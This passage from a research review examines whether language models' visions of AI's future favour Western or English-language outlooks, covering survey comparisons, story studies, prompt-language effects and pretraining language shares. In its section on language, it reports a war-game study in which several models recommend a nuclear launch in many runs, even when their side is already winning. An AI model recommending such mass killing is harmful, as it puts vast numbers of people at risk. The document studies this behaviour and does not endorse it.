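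A high score can also be an accident. A model that gave all three options the same probability would score 0.72 against country A and 0.84 against country B. It would appear to favour country B only because opinion there is more evenly divided. This is a realistic problem, because *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries were very close together, near the middle of most scales.

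Even the country with the highest score may be a poor match. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, and it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the United States, 41% of people chose that option, compared with 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia. The model was closest to the Americans but didn't answer much like them. *CultureBank* (2024) also measures how much the scores vary between countries and treats less variation as better balance. But a model equally unlike everyone would also score well on that measure.

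GlobalOpinionQA covers subjects such as politics, religion and technology in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI's future. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether agreement on some values predicts agreement on others. They grouped countries by six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups using fewer. With only a few, they did hardly better than chance. A model's answers could be close to American views on religion but far from them on AI.

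### What people say about AI

Surveys about AI give a more direct comparison, although most ask how people feel about AI rather than what future they imagine. In a Pew survey of 25 countries from spring 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). "More excited" was not the most common answer in any country. Americans have become slightly gloomier since then, with 52% more concerned and 9% more excited in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

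The polling company Ipsos gets more positive answers. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that 59% of people in Ipsos's 2025 survey thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, but 52% said these products made them nervous. Agreement with statements about AI was very high in Indonesia and China and among the lowest in Japan. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points in a year. The AI Index takes these global figures from Ipsos, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

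The two surveys covered different countries, but part of the gap probably comes from their questions, since someone can expect more benefits than drawbacks and still feel more concerned than excited. The samples have limits too. Pew Research Center reports that older people in many countries were less likely to give an answer, and that a median of 14% of adults had heard nothing about AI. Ipsos interviews people mostly online, so its respondents in poorer countries tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population.

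The largest set of open-ended answers comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude then rated each person's attitude to AI from 1 to 7 and sorted their hopes and concerns into categories. It rated 67% of them as positive (5 or more).

| Region | Interviews (approx.) | Attitude not positive | Worried about jobs and the economy |
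|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The regions differ more in what people want. Many users in Africa couldn't raise capital and hoped AI would let them start a business without it. People in Central and South Asia mentioned learning more often than average. In East Asia, 15% wanted financial independence, the highest share of any region, and some linked it to looking after their parents. North Americans worried more about weak regulation, while East Asians worried more about losing the ability to think for themselves.

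The interviewees were users of one company's product who liked it enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. The opening question was also personal ("what would AI do for you?"), so the answers may be weak evidence of the society people want. Anthropic did not offer Claude in mainland China, so the East Asian figures provide little evidence about people there.

A deeper problem with national surveys is that they can link a model's answers to a country, but not to the writing it learned from. A model that gave hopeful answers would match Indonesian responses better than American ones, even if it had learned those answers from the writing of executives in California. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of American AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. A low similarity score with the American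 public therefore wouldn't show that a model is free of American influence.

### Coding open-ended futures

Researchers can avoid fixed options by asking a model open-ended questions about the future. A researcher writes a prompt that names no culture, collects many answers in separate conversations, and lists themes with rules for recognising each one. Several coders then label the answers independently, and the researcher compares how often each theme appears in the model's answers and in people's answers to the same prompt. Lantta's study of 2050 followed part of this procedure but had no human group. Researchers can also ask for fiction, as *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) does.

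Asking for open-ended writing is closer to how people use chatbots, and the results can differ greatly from a survey's. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models 62 political statements, first with multiple-choice options and then asking them to write something like a blog post. On roughly a third of the statements, the two models they compared mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in the open one, while the reverse never happened.

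With open answers, the hard part is coding them. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to label theirs, and its labels matched those of human coders in at least 99% of cases. But GPT-4 only had to decide whether a text agreed with a statement, in responses to prompts that asked for a clear position. Deciding whether a story treats AI as a tool or as a relative is much harder.

When labels involve values, people disagree with each other almost as much as models disagree with people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared labels on a scale where 0 means an exact match. Human coders were 0.35 apart, a group of models was 0.39 from the humans, and random labels were 0.69 from them. With broader categories, the humans were only 0.12 apart and the models were 0.22 from them. Broad themes therefore give more reliable results, but they may merge the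 differences that matter most here. For example, the label "community" could cover both a neighbourhood app and Mhlambi's idea of personhood.

Coders also bring their own outlook, and the list of themes they use can reflect a particular outlook too, like the mainly Western list used to compare four countries' newspapers. Coders can also misread politeness. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages. Model answers in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi avoided direct refusals, which would be impolite. A coder used to blunter English might read a polite rejection of AI as mild approval.

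### Finding what is missing

To test for omissions, a researcher first needs a list of themes that people from a region mention. The researcher then compares how often each theme appears in people's answers and in model answers of similar length. If a theme is missing from the model's answers, the researcher can ask the model what else might happen, and then name the tradition directly. These follow-up questions help show whether the model can produce the theme but leaves it out by default.

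People also leave out many themes. Only 6.7% of the users Anthropic interviewed brought up existential risk, 5% mentioned bias or discrimination, and 4% mentioned AI's environmental costs. A chatbot that describes 2050 without mentioning human extinction is therefore like most of these users. An omission is evidence of a slant only if people from the region mention the theme clearly more often than the model does. If few people in Nairobi mention Ubuntu when they talk about AI, its absence from a model's answers may be a loss, but it doesn't make the model less typical of Nairobi.

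Searching a model's answers for keywords is a weak test of whose future it favours. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models advise an imaginary nuclear power whose opponent couldn't retaliate. When the side it advised was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the harm to people, but no model named Hiroshima or Nagasaki. A search for those names would have found nothing, although Japan's nuclear history is a plausible source of the difference. Similarly, a model might draw on *buen vivir* without using the term.

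### Tracing answers to training text

Tracing starts with an unusual feature of an answer, such as the paperclips in Claude's "secret goal". The researcher searches the training text for passages with that feature, then checks whether they helped cause it by using influence estimates or retraining, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with small models.

Most researchers can't trace the answers of widely used chatbots to their training data, because the companies don't publish it. Touchent could not inspect the data either, and looked at Wikipedia instead. Japanese Wikipedia has articles, with no English equivalents, on pianos and streetcars that survived the atomic bombs. This shows that relevant text exists in Japanese, but not that it changed the model's advice. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the training data of its OLMo models, and a tool that finds passages matching a model's output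 word for word. Exact matches are most useful for tracing stock phrases.

Kauk's proposed test, which would remove published estimates of extinction risk from the training data, suits this method better than most because a filter can find numbers and survey reports fairly easily. The filter would still miss articles that call the risk "small but real", and a model could infer a similar figure from them.

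### Wording, option order and language

Small changes to a question can make a model appear to hold a different view. Röttger and colleagues changed only the opening words, for example asking for a model's "thoughts" on a statement instead of its "view". Across ten such versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and a model from Mistral on 14. Most earlier studies that used these statements had forced models to pick a side. When models weren't forced to, many of their answers chose none of the options, and these usually gave arguments for both sides.

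Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the options in 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, and separately asked five models to reply with a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study that used only one format could therefore mistake an effect of that format for a national outlook.

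They also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The model ranked countries when the scale had no neutral option, but when they added "no preference", it chose that every time. The forced answers may still matter, because people often ask models to choose, as in the requests for investment tips that Trabelsi and colleagues studied. But a slight lean that appears only when a model has to choose is weak evidence of a settled preference.

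Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be steadier. In Kauk's 2026 survey of extinction risk, every run of a model at a given setting named the same cause in 72% of cases. The probability estimates varied more. A single answer had a reliability of 0.54, meaning that just over half of the variation reflected lasting differences between models and settings and the rest was noise. Averaging five answers raised the reliability to 0.85. The survey repeated one English prompt, however, and recent models can still be very sensitive to changes in wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent told it to write its reasoning in English, which it presumably did anyway.

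Touchent used the same instruction to separate the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of the language the model reasoned in. With an English prompt and an order to reason in Japanese, the launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it was 80%, which was not a significant change. The language of reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in nearly all conditions in every language, so this result doesn't apply to models in general. But a researcher who translates only the question may miss most of the effect of language.

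Translation can also distort the question. Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the survey questions it would answer, then asked native speakers among the authors to check the translations. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation isn't enough, because a translated prompt may keep English names or refer to things that make little sense locally. They recommend adapting prompts to each culture, but the more a prompt changes, the less certain it is that responses in two languages answer the same question.

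Finally, a model's training data may include the surveys. Kauk notes that the question about extinction and published answers to it may both have been in the training data. A model trained on Pew's reports could reproduce Kenyan opinion about AI when given a survey but not reflect it when asked for a story.

### A study that could answer the question

A good study would start from a claim that could be proved wrong. For example, it could claim that when a prompt names no country, models describe futures closer to those found among people in the United States and Britain, and in English-language writing about AI, than to those found among people and in texts from elsewhere. The researchers would register this claim and their analysis plan in advance, as Khan and colleagues recommend, so that they couldn't choose the most striking result afterwards.

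A test could use five everyday requests, each worded four ways: a forecast for 2050, a future worth hoping for, a short story, career advice for a school leaver, and a question about what could go wrong. Local writers would draft the prompts in English, Mandarin, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili and Spanish from a shared brief, so that no version is a translation of another. Running each prompt in ten new conversations on each of 12 models from several countries would produce 14,400 answers. Extra runs would vary the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the prompt.

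Ten runs should be enough to average out most of the noise. If open-ended answers were as consistent as Kauk's estimates, the standard formula would give a reliability of about 0.92. More runs would not make up for having only 12 models, so the analysis should treat each model as one case. At least one model should have public training data so that researchers can try to trace any unusual themes.

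The human group would answer the same requests at the same length. With 400 people in each of six places (the United States and Britain together, China, India, Japan, Kenya and Mexico), a difference of less than about 7 percentage points between two places could easily be chance. Interviewers should meet people in person and accept spoken answers, to include people who are rarely online and to stop respondents from pasting in a chatbot's reply. In India and Kenya, some people should answer in English, to separate the effect of the language from that of the country.

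Three coders from each place would build a list of themes from local people's answers and a small library of local fiction, philosophy, policy and activism. The teams would then combine their lists, keeping any theme that even one team considered important. Each team would label mixed human and model answers without knowing who or what had written them. The answers would be translated into the team's own language, with country names removed. The researchers would publish each team's results separately, because if American coders found the models American and Kenyan coders found them Kenyan, the results would reflect the coders more than the models.

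The library matters because comparing a model with texts may give different results from comparing it with people. The researchers would use the same themes to label extracts from the library and English-language essays by executives and their critics. A model could resemble Altman's essays much more than it resembles the American public, or it could resemble China's "AI+" plan as much as it resembles those essays.

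The researchers would randomly split the American and British group in half, measure the distance between the halves, and treat any smaller difference as noise. The claim would fail if, for most models and most coding teams, the answers were no closer to the American and British people and English-language texts than to the others. It would also fail if the models were about equally far from everyone, which would suggest that chatbots have a style of their own. If the answers were closer only when the prompt was in English, the claim would hold only for English prompts. The claim that models leave out certain themes would need a separate test, and it would fail if people in Kenya, India or Mexico left out the same themes about as often as the models did.

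## Do models leave other traditions out?

Models often leave other traditions out by default, though usually they have some information about them. When a prompt names a country, models' answers move much closer to what people there say in surveys. Their stories still tend to be shallow, with local names and food added to a plot that could happen anywhere. Almost none of this evidence is about AI's future. It comes from short stories, surveys of values, a nuclear war game, comparisons between countries and questions about economic development, so it supports conclusions about AI only indirectly.

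### Default answers about development and places

McKenna and Tshuma, who work at two South African universities, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot four questions about development between September 2025 and February 2026. The questions included "How can African countries achieve development?" and "What do developing countries need?" The 16 answers listed much the same needs for developing countries: good governance, infrastructure, skilled workers, a more varied economy, technology and protection from climate change. When the models were asked to explain the difference between the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds, all four answers included a warning that the distinction was too simple but still used it.

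None of them included the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's argument that underdevelopment is a product of colonial extraction, not an early stage that every country passes through. They also left out the Egyptian economist Samir Amin, Ubuntu economics, and *ujamaa*, the village-based socialism of Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere. One answer from Claude mentioned the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, but only to note that people disagree about aid.

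McKenna and Tshuma call their study small and exploratory, and they had no human answers for comparison. An economist in Nairobi, given a few paragraphs to say what developing countries need, might also list roads, schools and electricity and cite nobody. McKenna and Tshuma also don't report how often the models named Western economists. If the models named hardly anyone, the fact that they left out Amin means little. The absence of Rodney's argument is better evidence, because a writer can explain it in a sentence without naming him. But the models briefly mentioned colonialism, so part of the disagreement is about how much colonialism explains.

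Like the leapfrogging view of AI, these answers treat technology as something poor countries lack and need to obtain. African critics of extraction start instead from the labour and minerals that Africans already supply.

*The silicon gaze*, by Kerche, Zook and Graham, tested ChatGPT on a far larger scale. Between March and May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They covered 311 qualities and compared countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. They asked about every pair twice, once in each order. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model rejected it both times, and otherwise scored zero.

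The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT systematically favours wealthier, Western regions. Asked where people are smarter, ChatGPT placed every high-income country in the top group and most African countries in the lowest, with Chad last. It ranked France first for "artsy" people and China only in the middle, despite China's thousands of years of art and literature.

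The researchers told the model to pick one place and say nothing else. That instruction can turn a very slight tendency into a firm ranking, and people rarely use chatbots this way. Kerche and colleagues also print one ordinary answer, which is closer to what a user would see. When asked for the best country in the world, ChatGPT explained several ways of judging, but every country it listed was rich and most were Western. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that a careful, qualified answer can still leave out most of the world.

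Kerche and colleagues attribute China's middling position partly to the shortage of non-English text in the training data. This is plausible, but they could not inspect the data. They also asked every question in English, so they can't say whether ChatGPT would have ranked China higher if asked in Chinese.

### Stories with a country in the prompt

A little context can change a model's answer greatly. McKenna and Tshuma also asked the models to continue stories about named characters. Given only the name Sioux McKenna, ChatGPT wrote about someone in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna tried again while logged in to her own account, the character became a researcher in the South African town of Makhanda who drinks rooibos tea.

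Naming a nationality has a smaller effect. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in all. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed to match.

Most of the stories had the same plot. The main character lives in or returns to a village or small town and finds that people have lost touch with their traditions. The character then brings the people back together, often by organising a festival. In the American version, a woman escapes a stressful job in the city. In the Norwegian version, forest spirits warn a local girl about developers or extreme weather. In one story from Ghana, young people are "absorbed in smartphones and the lure of the city" until the main character teaches everyone traditional dances.

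Some stories are exceptions. In some Indian stories, the main character wants to leave the village to get an education, though many of these characters come back. The Palestinian stories involve an obvious conflict, and their characters stand firm with their community, almost always near an olive tree.

Rettberg and Wigers compare the shared plot to Hallmark films, which are formulaic American television romances. They closely read the stories for only four nationalities, sampled many others and used word counts for the rest. The prompt may also have encouraged the emphasis on heritage, since someone who asks for "a Ghanaian story" probably wants it to be recognisably Ghanaian. GPT-4o-mini is a small and now old model.

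In the Ghanaian story, technology is the problem. This is almost the opposite of the futures that models describe when nobody names a country, such as those in Lantta's collection, where technology solves problems. If models treat a nationality as a request for tradition, adding "in Ghana" to a question about AI could produce more villages and festivals and fewer Ghanaian engineers. This could happen without any hostility to Ghana, and the answer might even look respectful.

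### Local details in a generic plot

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of adapting a story to a culture. In "templated localisation", the writer puts local names, places and objects into a generic story. In "holistic localisation", the culture also shapes the plot, setting and values.

They illustrate the difference with a children's story about honesty. In the templated version, Mark stops for coffee in Chicago after baseball practice, or Biren stops for tea in Bangalore after cricket, and he returns the extra change he received by mistake. In the holistic version, Biren is a tired driver in Mumbai who has almost reached home when he finds a passenger's bag, and he turns back through the traffic to return it.

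To find out which kind models write, the researchers had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of topic and nationality, or 120,625 in total. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify each story's nationality. On GPT-4o mini's stories it scored 0.968, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.005.

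Next, they removed the words most strongly associated with each nationality. Once the top 11% were gone, the classifier did no better than guessing. For the other models, this took between 9% and 17%. The remaining text was more alike across nationalities than the original stories were. For example, a phrase about a young boy with a local name appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly use templates. The main evidence is that nationality made little difference to the wording once the researchers removed the local words. Two of GPT-4o mini's stories on the same topic then shared about 2.5% of their four-word sequences if they were for the same nationality, and about 2% if they were for different ones. Such low percentages mean the stories were not near-copies, although counting shared wording can miss a plot that two stories tell in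 different words.

A comparison with stories written by people would help here too. Children's stories about honesty tend to be formulaic, and those by Indian and Canadian authors might also be hard to tell apart if the names, cities and food were removed. The models were older or fairly small, and each received a one-sentence prompt in English.

The distinction still helps in judging futures with AI. "AI tutors help children in Nairobi" is templated if the sentence works equally well for Toronto. By contrast, the Hawaiian story "Dreams of Kuanoʻo" would, even without its names, still describe a state that makes every visitor use an AI guide and obey local customs. A test like the one Bhatt and colleagues ran could show whether a model's Kenyan, Indian and Japanese futures differ in more than vocabulary, though people would have to check who holds power in each future and what counts as progress.

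### Changing the language

People who use a chatbot in their own language may expect it to answer from their own culture without being told to. Touchent's test of whether models would recommend a nuclear launch is the most dramatic evidence that language can change an answer. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 30 runs in which the model recommended a launch even though its side was already winning.

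| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79 | 85 | 68 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 97 |

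Claude Opus never launched here. But in a scenario where its side was losing and only a launch could win, it recommended one in 90% of English runs and 43% of Japanese runs. In one Japanese answer, it accepted defeat on the grounds that a nation that chooses mass killing to win doesn't deserve to win.

Touchent suggests that the cause is Japan's sociotechnical imaginary of nuclear technology, which was shaped by the atomic bombings and appears in works such as *Godzilla* and *Barefoot Gen*. This explanation fits the earlier finding that the language Sonnet had to reason in mattered more than the language of the prompt. A model might pick up the associations of Japanese words only when it reasons in Japanese.

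The French results make the explanation less convincing. Sonnet never launched in French when it was winning, although France has nuclear weapons and no comparable memory of being bombed with them. It also used moral vocabulary in 93% of these French runs, compared with 80% of the Japanese and 43% of the English ones. The French answers mostly called a launch excessive, while the Japanese ones more often mentioned the people it would kill. But a more general explanation, such as English prompting Sonnet to treat the scenario as a game to win, could account for the results in both languages.

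Switching away from English does not reliably make a model more cautious. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in every French and Portuguese run but only about half of the English ones. It is hard to believe that Portuguese speakers are keener on using nuclear weapons than English speakers, so the difference probably doesn't reflect speakers' views. Small differences in wording between the translated prompts may also have affected the results. However, Gemini Pro's restraint in Japanese can't come from reading its own translation, because Claude translated the prompts.

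*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) covered many more languages and reached a more reassuring conclusion. The researchers wrote five story premises about imaginary cultures, translated them into 92 languages and asked four models to outline the rest of each story. They used DeepSeek-V3 and small or mid-priced versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT. They then translated the outlines back into English and used another model to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar stories would have similar numbers.

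On average, models' stories in other languages were not skewed towards those in English, Chinese or Spanish, the languages with the most training text. If models always imagined societies in an English way, we would expect the other stories to cluster around the English ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models' portrayals of imaginary cultures are not skewed towards the dominant languages.

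The exception was stories in southern African languages, which formed a tight group close to English in Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini. The researchers suggest that models trained on little text in a language rely on what they learned from other languages. If so, writing to a model in a language such as Zulu might least help the people whose ideas are already hardest to find online.

The evidence for the reassuring part of the result is limited. An average over 92 languages can be far from English even if the stories in 30 of them are close to it. The study had only one outline for each combination of model, premise and language, so it is hard to separate the effect of a language from ordinary variation between attempts. Translation back into English could also have removed some cultural differences and added others, particularly for languages that translation software handles badly.

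One of the story premises comes closer to AI's future than anything else in these studies. In it, a strange word guides every decision a tribe makes, and the people split when a linguist uses AI to turn the word into logic. The researchers report only the average position of all five stories, so their results don't show whether the Hindi or Zulu versions favor the linguist more often than the English one.

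Touchent found that language can change a model's decision, and Zhang and colleagues found that stories don't simply cluster around English. Neither study compared the models' answers with those of people who speak the languages. A Japanese answer that differs from an English one may still be unlike anything most Japanese people would say. Researchers can make this comparison with surveys, and two studies cited in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) found that changing the prompt's language does not consistently reduce the Western slant in survey answers.

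### Knowledge that models have but don't volunteer

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" when asked what colour pumpkins are in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) uses this example to distinguish knowledge that a model lacks from knowledge that it has but uses only when the prompt calls for it.

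They gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one from another country. For example, a question might ask which of two names is more common "here". They asked in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They call the difference between the two conditions the explicit–implicit localisation gap:

gap = share of local answers when an English prompt names the country − share when the prompt is in the local language and names no country

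The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. It was smaller in larger models, at 22 points for Google's Gemma 2 27B and 35 for the 9B version. A single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap, so a sentence about where the user lives wasn't always necessary.

The researchers also changed the smaller Gemma model's answers without changing the prompt. They recorded its internal activity with and without the sentence about the user's country, and subtracted one average from the other:

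v = average activity with the country − average activity without it

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of v to its activity while it wrote its answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each country, and guessing would score 50%.

| Country | Language alone | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62 | 78 | 88 |
| France | 60 | 67 | 90 |
| Russia | 55 | 74 | 86 |
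| Turkey | 56 | 70 | 91 |
| United States | 60 | 74 | 90 |

When the prompt's language was the only clue to the country, the model did only slightly better than guessing. It had learned most of the answers, since it gave them when told the country. More surprisingly, the same was true for the United States. A plain English prompt produced the American answer only 60% of the time, so on these questions the small model was closer to choosing at random than to defaulting to the American answer.

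Some of this caution is reasonable. A person who writes in French may live in Dakar or Montreal, and no one can say which name is common "here" without knowing where the person lives. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities when it had no cultural context. But a model doesn't need to know where the user lives to mention several regions in a default answer about the world in 2050.

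When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for short stories, naming the country also made the stories more alike and more stereotypical, although the change in similarity was small, especially for GPT-4o. Steering kept more of the variety. A model acting as judge rated the steered stories less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture, but no readers from those cultures checked its ratings.

Daryani and colleagues found a similar gap in four much newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked each model to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey, then placed the estimates on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on physical and economic security to one on tolerance, participation and quality of life.

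When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. When the prompt named the country, the average error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, which represents the average of the world's values. A model that always answered from the centre would therefore have had a smaller average error than any of the four did when no country was named.

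The models were much worse at reproducing change. Their estimates for a country best matched a survey taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical estimate captured only 45% to 68% of the movement, depending on the model. In six other countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, values had moved one way and then turned back. Across these six countries, the four models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases. Specifying the year of the latest survey barely changed their accuracy.

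This might mean that the models never learned how these countries changed, but Daryani and colleagues point out that the models could contain this information even if a date in the prompt doesn't easily draw it out. A lack of text is not an obvious explanation, because four of the five countries and territories with the largest errors were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and most of these have plenty of text online in their own languages.

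So models mostly have the relevant knowledge of names, everyday facts and survey values, but don't use it unless prompted. The same seems to be true of the thinkers missing from the answers about development. McKenna and Tshuma suggest that African theories are too rare in the training data to appear in answers, but they also accept that models can write about African thinkers when asked. Both can be true, because the training data may contain enough about Rodney for a model to explain his argument, but far more about the World Bank's approach.

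They also claim that models can write about African ideas but can't think from within them. None of these studies tests this. One test would be to give a model a new case, such as a foreign company's offer to build a data centre in Ghana, and ask what follows from Rodney's argument. Scholars who know Rodney's work could then compare the model's answer with their own students' answers, without knowing which was which. If the model merely added the word "colonial" to a standard list of benefits and drawbacks, it would be doing the same kind of templating that Bhatt and colleagues found in children's stories.

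### How much of this applies to AI's future

Models probably answer questions about AI differently when the question names a country, as they do with questions about trivia and values. The difference appears in both small models from 2024 and leading ones from 2026. It would also explain why DeepSeek could write Lantta's futures without naming any Chinese practice, though it could surely name many if asked.

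Naming a country may not work as well for AI's future as it does for pumpkins. Japanese pumpkins are mostly green, but Indians don't share a single vision of the future with AI. A model asked about India could describe the government's "AI for All" strategy and leave out the families who lost their food rations to faulty automated checks. Comparing a model's answers with a country's average survey response can miss this problem, because a model can match the average without representing any of the people who disagree with it.

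The evidence for shallow adaptation is also older than the evidence that naming a country helps. The two large collections of stories come from models that companies have since replaced, and newer models may do better, especially with detailed prompts. Researchers could easily test this by asking current models for futures with AI in many countries, removing the local words, and comparing what remains.

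Being several years out of date may matter more for opinions about AI than for values, because those opinions can change faster. *Qiushi* published its warning that AI might threaten human survival only in November 2026. A model whose information about China was even a year old would leave out that warning, and might still produce the claim that Chinese thinkers are calm about AI because they learned from Daoism to accept change.

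## How does pretraining text shape a model's view of AI's future?

A controlled experiment in 2026 showed that pretraining text about AI can change how a model acts when it plays an AI system. It is less certain how far such text determines which future a model describes. English is estimated to make up most of the training text of several widely used models, but the amount of English alone is a poor guide to the futures a model will describe, because people write about many different futures in English and about some of the same ones in other languages.

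### English on the web and in training text

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of those pages with its share of the world's speakers.

| Language | Common Crawl pages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
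| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Common Crawl counts each page under its main language. Counting websites instead gives English a larger share, 49.7% in June 2026 according to W3Techs (2026). However, OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites exist in several languages, with an average of five. A count by site can easily miss the extra versions.

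Some widely spoken languages hardly appear online. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, point out that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but a minimal presence on the platforms that matter most for training. Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large one. Javanese people's ideas may be less scarce online than their language, since many of them also write in Indonesian.

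Developers then filter the web text, which usually raises the share of English. Few publish the resulting language mix, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates it. Takase and Honda had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and used software to identify the languages, assuming that a model writes in roughly the same mix of languages as its training data.

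| Source | English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, US) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 3 (Google, US) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, China) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Sarashina2.2 (SB Intuitions, Japan) | 73.7% | 2.0% | 21.3% |

For Llama 2, whose developer did publish its language mix, the method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the published figures. This shows that the method puts languages in about the right order, but not that its percentages are exact. The models studied are also small versions of older models, and the leading closed models may differ.

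Developers filter pretraining text by language and by quality. The makers of one corpus told Leon-Leee, in *about language distribution*, that they had discarded every Common Crawl document their software did not identify as English. The developers of the Swiss model *Apertus* (2025) kept far more languages. In 20 large ones, including Chinese, Arabic and Indonesian, they selected the top 10% or 33% of documents by quality, and in the other languages they sampled documents at random. Because someone has to decide what counts as good writing, a quality filter can change whose writing remains even if each language's share stays the same.

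Digitised books add long, edited texts, but only from traditions that someone has printed and scanned. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite a finding that Meta trained its first LLaMA model on about 170,000 books. The writers they name as examples, including Margaret Atwood and Stephen King, all write in English. Academic publishing is also uneven. Jaygbay reports in *Generative AI in Global Scientific Knowledge Production* that Africa has 19% of the world's people but produces 1.2% of its scientific output, and that global databases often overlook oral history and unpublished reports.

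### How much writing about AI's future is in English?

None of these counts separates text about AI's future from text on other subjects. English could make up a larger share of the text about AI's future than of other text, because so many AI companies and their critics are American or British. Its share could also be smaller, if Chinese newspapers write about AI more often than English-language websites do.

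The share depends on two numbers. If *e* is the share of English in all text, and *r* is how many times more often English texts discuss AI's future than other texts do, then:

English share of text about AI's future = *e* × *r* / (*e* × *r* + 1 − *e*)

The table applies this formula to three of Takase and Honda's figures. The values of *r* are invented.

| Source | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
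|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | 43% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 | 58% | 73% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 86% | 92% | 96% |

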